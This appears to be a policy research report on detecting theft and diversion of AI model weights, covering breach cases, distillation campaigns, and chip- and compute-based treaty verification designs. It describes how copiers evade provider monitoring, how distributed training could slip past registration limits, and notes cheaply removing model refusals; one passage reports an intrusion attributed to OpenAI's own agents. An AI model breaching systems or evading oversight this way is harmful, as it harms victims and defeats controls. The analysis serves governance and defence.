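The nearest thing to a confirmed theft of weights in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. Its first public notice, on 9 October, reported no sign that the intruders had reached model data (杨, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 2026). On 24 October intruders got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider, which Fireworks detected the same day. It did not announce until 9 November that the intruders had reached some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*,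 2026). Both 杨's report and 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) specify that this included unfinished model weights.

Fireworks therefore noticed each intrusion fairly quickly but took much longer to determine, or at least to announce, what the intruders had accessed. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the first intrusion, which would make that delay 34 days from discovery. If the intruders accessed the models in the second intrusion, the delay was 16 days (own arithmetic). Nobody has published when the misuse of credentials began, so the full interval is unknown.

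The customers, who owned the data, heard about the breach secondhand. The software company Notion heard about the incident on 2 November and learned four days later that the intruders might have reached its own customers' data, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. An AI developer that keeps its weights with a cloud provider could also learn secondhand that they had been copied.

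The Fireworks intruders were criminals who wanted money, and the company links the attack to "LLMJacking", in which hackers take over a business's access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Greig cites a report by Google's security teams in which fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and some organisations' bills reached $1 million before they cut off the access. At $100,000 a day, a bill takes ten days to reach $1 million (own arithmetic). Victims notice bills of this size, but a thief who runs stolen weights on their own chips creates no bill for the owner.

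### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took trade secrets rather than a frontier model's weights, but his case is useful because prosecutors had to establish when the copying took place. According to the indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's documents into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded those, so Google's systems did not identify them as company documents. The original indictment alleged that he uploaded more than 500 files.

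Google did catch a later upload. Ding sent more files to another personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China, and a company investigator questioned him within a week. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese start-up at an investors' conference in Beijing. It then searched his past activity and found the earlier year of uploads, almost eight months after they had ended.

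The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him that March. A jury convicted him on 29 January 2026, more than three and a half years after the first upload. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) describes him as the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act and says much of the material concerned Google's own AI chips.

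The 587 days are a poor estimate of how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed at a company that monitors large transfers, because a few hundred documents are much easier to move unnoticed than several terabytes of weights. They are more informative about insiders. Google had the evidence in its own records all along but searched them only after Ding appeared on stage.

### Why few known cases do not show few thefts

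Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave the Senate three examples of stolen AI secrets in April 2026: Ding's files, information a hacker took from OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers. None of the stolen material was model weights. Reuters has said that few cases of weight theft are known. Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to AI companies about protecting models in letters dated 30 September 2026, but a single member of Congress cannot compel them to answer.

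A theft enters the public record only if the holder notices it and someone discloses it. In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff about an intrusion but did not tell the public, which learned of it from the *New York Times* in July 2024.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu published the files, the Fireworks hackers belonged to a group that makes money from stolen access, and Ding advertised his new company. A government that took weights for its own use would do none of these things. No one discovered any of these cases by counting files.

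Suppose each theft has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public (an invented figure). There would then be a 59 percent chance that five thefts all stayed secret (own arithmetic). If most thefts stay hidden, the absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to collect answers from American models through fake accounts, which would make less sense if they already had the models' weights. This is some evidence against widespread theft by those companies, though a spy agency might hold a model without sharing it with them.

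### How long intruders stay in company networks

Security companies measure "dwell time", the number of days from an intruder's first access until the victim discovers it. Mandiant reported a worldwide median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 26 days when an outsider told the victim, which was how more than half of the victims found out.

Mandiant's figures come from its own clients and leave out every intrusion that nobody found. Ransomware also pulls the median down, because the attackers announce themselves to get paid. Spies stay in a network far longer. In September 2025 Mandiant described a suspected Chinese campaign against American law firms, software providers and technology companies in which the intruders stayed for 393 days on average. For an AI developer worried about a foreign government, that average is probably a better guide than the general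 median, although it covers only one campaign by an unusually careful group.

Two incidents from 2026 add evidence about delay, though neither was a theft of weights. On 11–13 July an automated attacker broke into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that by 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began, OpenAI had publicly attributed it to OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI says that its security team found the activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact. The second incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government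 received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later (own arithmetic).

### Distillation: copying by accumulation

Companies routinely distil their own models, training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. American developers object when a competitor does this to their models in breach of their terms of use. Such copying resembles protracted diversion because each taking is small, but the provider sends out every answer itself and usually has a log of it.

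The most detailed disclosure is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: DeepSeek (over 150,000), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and MiniMax (over 13 million). The companies mostly wanted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using other software. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for DeepSeek's own training.

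Because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in the accusation and a political one, because it supports export controls on chips. But Just Security reports a similar accusation from OpenAI, which told the House China committee in the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

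The February disclosure gives no start dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the three campaigns went unnoticed. But Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic released a new model while it was monitoring the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic told two senators in a letter of 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This campaign was larger than the three earlier ones combined, and it began two months after Anthropic had publicly described its detection methods. Detection does not seem to have deterred the operators, perhaps because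 their main penalty was losing some accounts.

Each account also looks harmless, because the campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, or about 26 per account, no more than a busy office worker might send. If a typical answer ran to 1,000 tokens of four bytes each, the total was about 115 gigabytes, or an average of 30 kilobytes a second (own arithmetic). Limits on outgoing data that would make a theft of weights take months would let all of this through as ordinary customer traffic.

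Providers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Providers can also send suspected copiers subtly altered answers, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse service without knowing why. Even good monitoring would miss a developer that buys records of other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route elusive.

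### The American advisory and China's replies

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

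The advisory came nearly two years after the campaigns it describes began, but OpenAI and Microsoft suspected copying much sooner. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI said in early 2025 that the two companies had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that OpenAI had investigated several companies, including DeepSeek. Most of the delay therefore came between the first suspicion and a formal public finding. An inspectorate that needed similar certainty before acting could wait just as long.

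Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a list of American models to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but that would still not explain how DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 by mid-2025. The errors do not refute the general charge, which several companies have made from their own records, but they make the advisory a poor source for when any particular campaign took place.

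The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which would be remarkable if true. Anthropic's safety documentation for Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and British and American government testers were examining K3 in July. Moonshot would have had less than eight weeks to collect the answers, train on them and finish the model (own arithmetic). Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide for part of that time, after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June.

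China rejects the accusations. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar charge. The Chinese foreign ministry called the charge "slander", according to an Ars Technica report summarised by 4o4-ai. Martindale reports that by mid-September China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

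Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge in material published with its 2025 *Nature* article on R1. It said that V3's training data came from web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not included those answers deliberately. This is plausible for the initial training, since such text is common on the web, but it does not address the traffic that Anthropic says it traced to individual DeepSeek researchers. American companies have done something similar to each other. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget.

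### What distillation transfers

Toner says that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation. The copier gets examples of what the stronger model does, but not its weights, its design or the methods its developer used. The copier also still needs their own model, chips to train it and people who know how. Someone who takes the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, including those they never thought to ask about.

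Distillation can still save a follower much work, because good training data is scarce and expensive. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the data used in GLM-5.3's further training may have come from American models. They also call DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out distilled data. Counting that data would raise V3's cost without changing the number of chip-hours its training took.

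Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is probably right, because a copier chooses which answers to train on and has little reason to collect refusals. But a copier can only train on answers the original gives, so an ability that the provider reliably blocks is hard to obtain through distillation, whereas stolen weights would contain it.

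Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. The agencies describe it as the core of the companies' work, while Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they keep up, and warns against assuming that Chinese advances rest on theft. Her position fits the published evidence better. A count of exchanges measures only how hard a company tried, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies compare a model trained on the American models' answers with one trained without them.

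It is hard to say how many answers would count as a significant quantity, because the number needed depends on the skill, the quality of the answers and what the student model can already do. In March 2023, Stanford researchers taught the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions with 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models. The campaigns that Anthropic reported range from 150,000 to 28.8 million exchanges, a factor of 192 (own arithmetic). A fixed limit would therefore catch some harmless customers and miss a copier who asked well-chosen questions.

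## Draft treaties and verification designs: chips and computation as the quantity

Most designs for AI agreements count chips and training computation, because inspectors can keep track of chips but not of copied files. Chips are easier to track because only a few companies control key steps in their production. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. An inspectorate could record each chip at the factory and follow it from owner to owner, but it would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

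### Sampling chips to catch a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes detecting the training of large models, such as the 2022 language model Chinchilla, by inspecting a random sample of chips. Developers spread a large model's weights over many chips during training. Built-in software on each chip would interrupt it at random moments to save a snapshot of the weights held in its memory. The owner would keep the snapshot, and inspectors would see only a hash of it, which they could use later to check that the owner had produced the right snapshot.

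The owner must also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors select a chip, they check its serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. The owner must then show which training run produced each snapshot. To test whether the transcript is genuine, the two sides rerun short segments of the training on a secure cluster that both trust. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run used.

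Inspectors need to find only one chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run. The number of chips they have to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (Tm ÷ T), where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

The table explains the symbols and gives the values for one of Shavit's cases.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H | Size of the training run | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
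| a | FLOP one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100) |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Number of chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Monitoring period | 30 days |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 90 percent |
| q | Chance that one inspected chip provides evidence | 0.3 percent |
| s | Chips to inspect in each period | About 63 |

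The run needs 314 chips for a year, which is 0.314 percent of the owner's stock. About 95 percent of those chips save at least one snapshot in any 30 days, so inspecting a randomly chosen chip has a 0.3 percent chance of revealing the run. Shavit calculates that a 90 percent chance of catching it requires 771 inspections a year. The owner gains little by training faster, because that takes more chips. About 3,800 chips could finish the run in 30 days, but 63 inspections in that month would still have a 90 percent chance of catching it (own arithmetic).

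Large runs are easier to catch than small ones. With the same 100,000 chips, inspectors would need 60 inspections a year to catch a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, but about 24,300 to catch one the size of the run that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Shavit also considers a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in that world would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require ten times as many inspections (own arithmetic).

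The scheme aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end, which is slow for a technology that people can copy in minutes. It guarantees this only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot from before a run passes the limit can't be used to prove a violation. Shavit suggests that inspectors who want to stop a run in progress could plan for a lower limit and inspect more chips. He accepts that people can copy the weights of a finished forbidden model without detection, and he leaves that problem out of the scheme.

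Some of the technical parts do not exist yet. In 2023 Shavit knew of no provably reliable way to detect a forged transcript. Inspectors also cannot easily tell training apart from other work done on the same chips, such as climate modelling, so he would exempt some chips at first. The transcripts also increase the risk of theft, because the owner has to store many intermediate versions of each model until inspectors have checked them.

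### The limits in a draft agreement

Scher and Abecassis's November 2025 draft, from the non-profit MIRI, would create a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence. Article IV limits training.

| Training run | Rule in Article IV |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve |
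| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that runs in the middle band require reporting but not approval, which contradicts their own article.

The draft would also require every set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed this limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

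They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it is a little less than DeepSeek used to train V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, and because they expect models trained with less compute to be safe with current methods. They warn that their numbers "should still be treated only as guesses".

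The IAEA's advisers also called their numbers provisional in 1977, and the agency still uses them. The draft treaty makes its limits easier to revise. The head of the coalition's technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to it.

Article V's rules for chips would be very close to material accountancy. Each state would submit a register of its chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so a state could not hide a removal by reporting that the chip had failed.

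Existing laws set higher thresholds and impose duties on developers who cross them instead of banning the training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists three thresholds. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who exceed 10^26 FLOP. A US executive order had a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 to January 2025.

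### From a number of chips to a deadline

A limit on training computation and a number of chips together give a conversion time:

training time = required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. The next table (own arithmetic) assumes H100s with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilisation.

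| Chips | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five, assuming 50 percent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. Inspectors who wanted to be cautious, as the IAEA is with its conversion times, would use the shorter figure.

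The IAEA's older rule was that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Under that rule, the deadline for detecting a violation of the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP depends on the size of the cluster. A yearly check would be more than enough for 16 chips. Inspectors would have to notice a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips within a month and the misuse of a 10,000-chip data centre within three days. At 100,000 chips they would have only seven hours, so visits would be useless and the site would need continuous monitoring.

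Scher and colleagues call for continuous monitoring at declared sites. Monitoring would be weakest at the beginning, because states would have 120 days to find and register their chips. A state that secretly ran 10,000 chips for all 120 days could complete about forty forbidden runs (own arithmetic).

In one respect, these deadlines are more forgiving than those for a stolen file. If inspectors stop an unreported run halfway to 10^24 FLOP, the state has broken the rules, but its model is still below the size that the draft bans and within the range it allows with approval.

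Under the same assumptions, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours, or about 280,000 with Scher and colleagues' assumptions (own arithmetic). This amount of chip time is the closest equivalent to a significant quantity in any of these designs. An operator can divert it all at once, by using a whole data centre for a forbidden run for a few days, or gradually. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips with 200,000 unexplained chip-hours a month, the operator would have enough for a forbidden run after three and a half months.

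*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could use such a figure. In "compute accounting", the operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, inspectors check the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

Large sites make this difficult, as they do in nuclear accountancy. A centre with 10,000 chips provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors could leave no more than 0.8 percent of that time unexplained. At 100,000 chips the margin would be 0.08 percent, far smaller than the normal mismatch at a reprocessing plant (own arithmetic). Computer records can be that exact, but only if the operator has not falsified them. Because a given ability takes less computation each year, the margin would have to keep shrinking to provide the same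 protection.

### Distributed training and the memory limit

These calculations assume that developers need many chips in one place. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips exchange data constantly. In distributed training, groups of chips at different sites work separately for a while and then exchange compressed updates, so slower connections are enough.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. Rahman puts the training computation at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the threshold for the draft agreement's ban. The model's results were broadly competitive with those of similar-sized models trained in conventional data centres, although one of those models, LLaMA-2-70B, dates from 2023.

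The second project, *Agora* (2026), was smaller, but its participants mostly used consumer graphics cards. They trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 machines whose owners could join or leave at any time. That is about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP (own arithmetic), enough to require approval under the draft. No participant ever held all the weights, so a thief who broke into one machine would get only part of the model. But inspectors would have no single site to visit.

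Large companies are working on the technique too. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research. According to Rahman, the method can mix different kinds of chips and keep training when some fail. Companies have good commercial reasons to want these capabilities, so an agreement could not treat work on distributed training as a sign of cheating.

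The draft agreement already forbids linking small clusters for a banned run, but the ban is hard to enforce if nobody has to register the clusters. MIRI's post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) therefore proposes adding a memory limit. A cluster would need registration if it exceeded 16 H100s in either computing power or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the original rule an unregistered cluster could hold a much larger model than the drafters had in mind.

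According to MIRI, the memory limit would force a cheat to use five times as many sites and nearly double the cost. Rahman, in a paper published a month later, also finds a fivefold increase in sites, but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The limit would make cheating more expensive without preventing it. Rahman concludes from simulations that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed limit on unregistered hardware, though the largest such run so far used about a hundredth of the computation he expects to be feasible. He puts more weight on tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers, because each additional site needs equipment and staff.

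Rahman also considers how long a cheat would be willing to wait. A long training run makes little sense while the field is moving quickly, because someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. The longest worthwhile run is roughly one year divided by the combined yearly growth rate of all three. At current rates that is about four and a half months. Under an agreement that slowed progress as much as Rahman assumes, it would be about two years. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in that time. An agreement that slowed the field would therefore make slow cheating more worthwhile, and deadlines based on today's pace would be too short.

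*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. This is uncertain because nobody has shown that distributed training can keep up with the best models. For now, the possibility is a stronger argument against relying on satellite images of data centres than against counting chips, since a distributed run still needs at least as many chips as one at a single site.

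### Testing the limits on a model that already exists

The draft agreement allows people to keep using existing models, so such use is not a failure by its own terms. But its numbers would be hard to use in an agreement about stolen or diverted models.

Sixteen H100s could hold the one-terabyte, trillion-weight model from the earlier examples, with 280 gigabytes left for the text it is processing, and their owner would not have to register them under either limit. A three-terabyte model would not fit unless the holder compressed it heavily, so the memory limit would help somewhat against theft of the largest models, although it was proposed for a different reason.

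The holder could do a lot with so few chips. Producing one token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses. If the model used all trillion weights for each token and the chips ran at 10 percent of their top speed, the cluster would produce 800 tokens a second, enough for 20 instances at 40 tokens a second each. That is 69 million tokens a day. The busy office worker in the earlier example has 26 exchanges of 1,000 tokens a day, so the cluster could serve more than 2,600 such people (own arithmetic). Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token and would run faster.

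Twenty instances are more than enough to advise one group on a biological weapon, or to search all day for a way into a particular company's network. On the same assumptions, 10,000 chips could run about 12,500 instances (own arithmetic), so a limit of 16 chips would still greatly restrict anyone who wanted to automate research or attack thousands of targets at once.

That restriction weakens if the holder has several small clusters. In distributed training, the clusters have to exchange updates, which takes time and may leave traces, but clusters that only run a model don't need to be connected. A hundred of them could run 2,000 separate instances, and the draft's rule against linking chips would be hard to apply because the clusters would not be linked.

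The limit on further training restricts some changes to a model more than others. At 40 percent utilisation, the 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1 amount to about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what the draft allows (own arithmetic). Sixteen H100s would need about a year to do that much training. Someone who wanted to add a broad new skill to a model they had taken would therefore have to break the rules and probably use a larger cluster.

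Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The 10^22 FLOP that the draft leaves entirely unsupervised would therefore be enough to train a trillion-weight model on 1.7 billion tokens. The 52,000 examples that Stanford researchers used to teach LLaMA to follow instructions would total about 52 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each (own arithmetic).

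Shavit's snapshots could in principle reveal a taken model on monitored chips. He considers ordinary use of a model a comparatively simple case, because inspectors could match the weights in memory to a declared model. The difficulty is finding the right chips. If 16 out of 100,000 chips ran the taken model for a year, inspectors would need about 15,000 inspections to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If it ran for only a month, they would have to do all 15,000 in that month (own arithmetic). Sampling would not help if the 16 chips were not on the register.

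### How much the designs would monitor

The designs differ in how much hardware inspectors need to watch, partly because they are meant to catch different violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deliberately limits its design to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Design | Hardware to monitor | Use of finished models |
| --- | --- | --- |
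| Shavit | A sample of specialised data-centre chips | Could be checked on those chips, but not on personal computers |
| Scher and Thiergart | Possibly even fairly small data centres | Requires knowing about every copy in use |
| Baker and colleagues | Projects with thousands of chips for several months | Mass deployment only |
| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Mostly left alone; control would need more invasive measures |

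Two thousand H100s running for two months could perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP (own arithmetic). A smaller project could therefore break MIRI's ban and still fall outside Baker and colleagues' scope. Their design suits overseeing the leading developers without intruding on everyone else. It would miss almost any use of a taken model, unless a state ran the model on a very large scale.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch much smaller sites. They expect a state that wants to cheat to spread its training over several centres with, for example, 5,000 chips each. One of the tools they find most promising would limit the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside. The link could carry text to users but could not keep up with the exchange of training updates. This limit is useful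 against forbidden training because it leaves ordinary use of a model unaffected, but for the same reason it would not stop a government from running a diverted model inside the group.

All four designs handle the use of models less well than training. Scher and Thiergart say monitoring inference is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because inspectors would have to know about all inference. They suggest keeping a model's weights inside a closely watched data centre. Shavit rejects exhaustive hardware-level enforcement because it would mean surveilling people's own computers.

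Scher and colleagues say that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They thought this acceptable because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. They add that an agreement would need controls on both training and use if a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed. Their judgement predates Mythos Preview and the other models of 2026, so negotiators would have to reassess it.

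For their plan to locate chips, track new ones and monitor what they do, Scher and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and a July 2025 report on verification from the Oxford Martin School. Baker and colleagues offer the widest range of methods, in six "layers" that could each provide evidence independently. The first uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices that intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power consumption. The remaining three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff.

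Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them, whereas the layers based on people need relatively little preparation. Only the layers based on people have much chance of finding a small unregistered cluster, since nobody would have fitted it with monitoring devices. But Baker and colleagues warn that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. A secret training run spread over hundreds of sites needs a large workforce, any member of which might talk, while running a taken model on two servers may need only a handful of people.

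## Modelling: whether detection can come before use

Detecting a diversion or theft prevents the use of the missing item only if

detection time + response time < conversion time

Detection time runs from when the material or model is taken until somebody notices, and response time runs from then until a government or company has stopped the holder. If the two together are longer than the time the holder needs to get a weapon or model working, detection cannot prevent the first use, though it may still help in other ways.

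### Cochran's objection

The IAEA's detection goal for plutonium metal fails this test. Conversion takes 7 to 10 days and the goal is one month, so a state that takes the metal the day after an inspection could finish the components about three weeks before inspectors return. Even weekly inspections would leave at most three days to respond (own arithmetic).

Cochran argues that instant detection would not be enough either. The IAEA's staff would have to prepare a report for its Board of Governors, and the Board would have to report to the UN Security Council. He thinks 7 to 10 days is too short even for these steps, which come before any diplomatic pressure. He also doubts that meeting the one-year goal for low enriched uranium would give timely warning.

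The usual reply is that safeguards also deter diversion, which is a stated aim of the IAEA's template agreement. A state that expects inspectors to catch it within a month may decide not to divert material, even if it could have a bomb by then. This is a fair reply, but deterrence depends on how bad the consequences of being caught would be. It is weakest against a state that expects its finished bomb to protect it from those consequences.

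### "Effective verification"

American officials faced a similar problem when they asked the Senate to approve the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles. At the hearings, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, defined "effective verification" to mean that if the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect it in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes this definition from a 1992 Senate report.

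Nitze had used similar words in a December 1987 speech, which appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He added in the speech that the ability to detect and respond also deters violations.

This standard is easier to meet than the inequality. It allows inspectors to miss small violations, and it sets the deadline at the point when the violator benefits, which may be long after it has its first weapon. Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile, but said it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that he told senators a secret force would have "steadily decreasing reliability". William Colby, a former CIA director, made the same distinction, accepting that the Soviets could hide several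 weapons but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

Critics were less confident. Senator Jesse Helms cited intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union might have up to 300 more missiles than the 650 it had declared. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that verification had failed to deter Soviet violations of earlier agreements, and that these violations were often militarily significant.

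Both sides can find some support in the treaty's record. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles. However, the United States only learned in early 1990 that three Eastern European countries had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, after East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. The 72 undeclared missiles equalled about 4 percent of the number eliminated (own arithmetic). Hafemeister considers the clear violations of the treaty militarily insignificant. He finds the SS-23 case confusing because the United States had shared missiles with West Germany.

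Nitze's argument applies poorly to AI models. A missile force requires many hidden missiles, but someone with one hidden copy of a model can make thousands more. The holder can also test the model privately on a few servers, and it does not become less reliable over time. A secret missile force takes years to build and then lasts, but a taken model loses its advantage over other models, perhaps within four months, and may be most valuable on the first day.

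In 1992 Secretary of State James A. Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. This addition suits AI better, because distillation and slow transfers of weights both involve taking small amounts at a time.

### Three cases for a taken model

The table applies the inequality to the conversion times estimated earlier. Each entry is the latest time detection could still prevent use, for assumed response times of a day, a week or 30 days (own arithmetic). "None" means even immediate detection would be too late.

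| Holder's position | Conversion time | One-day response | One-week response | 30-day response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished model, chips ready | Hours to 28 days | None to 27 days | None to 21 days | None |
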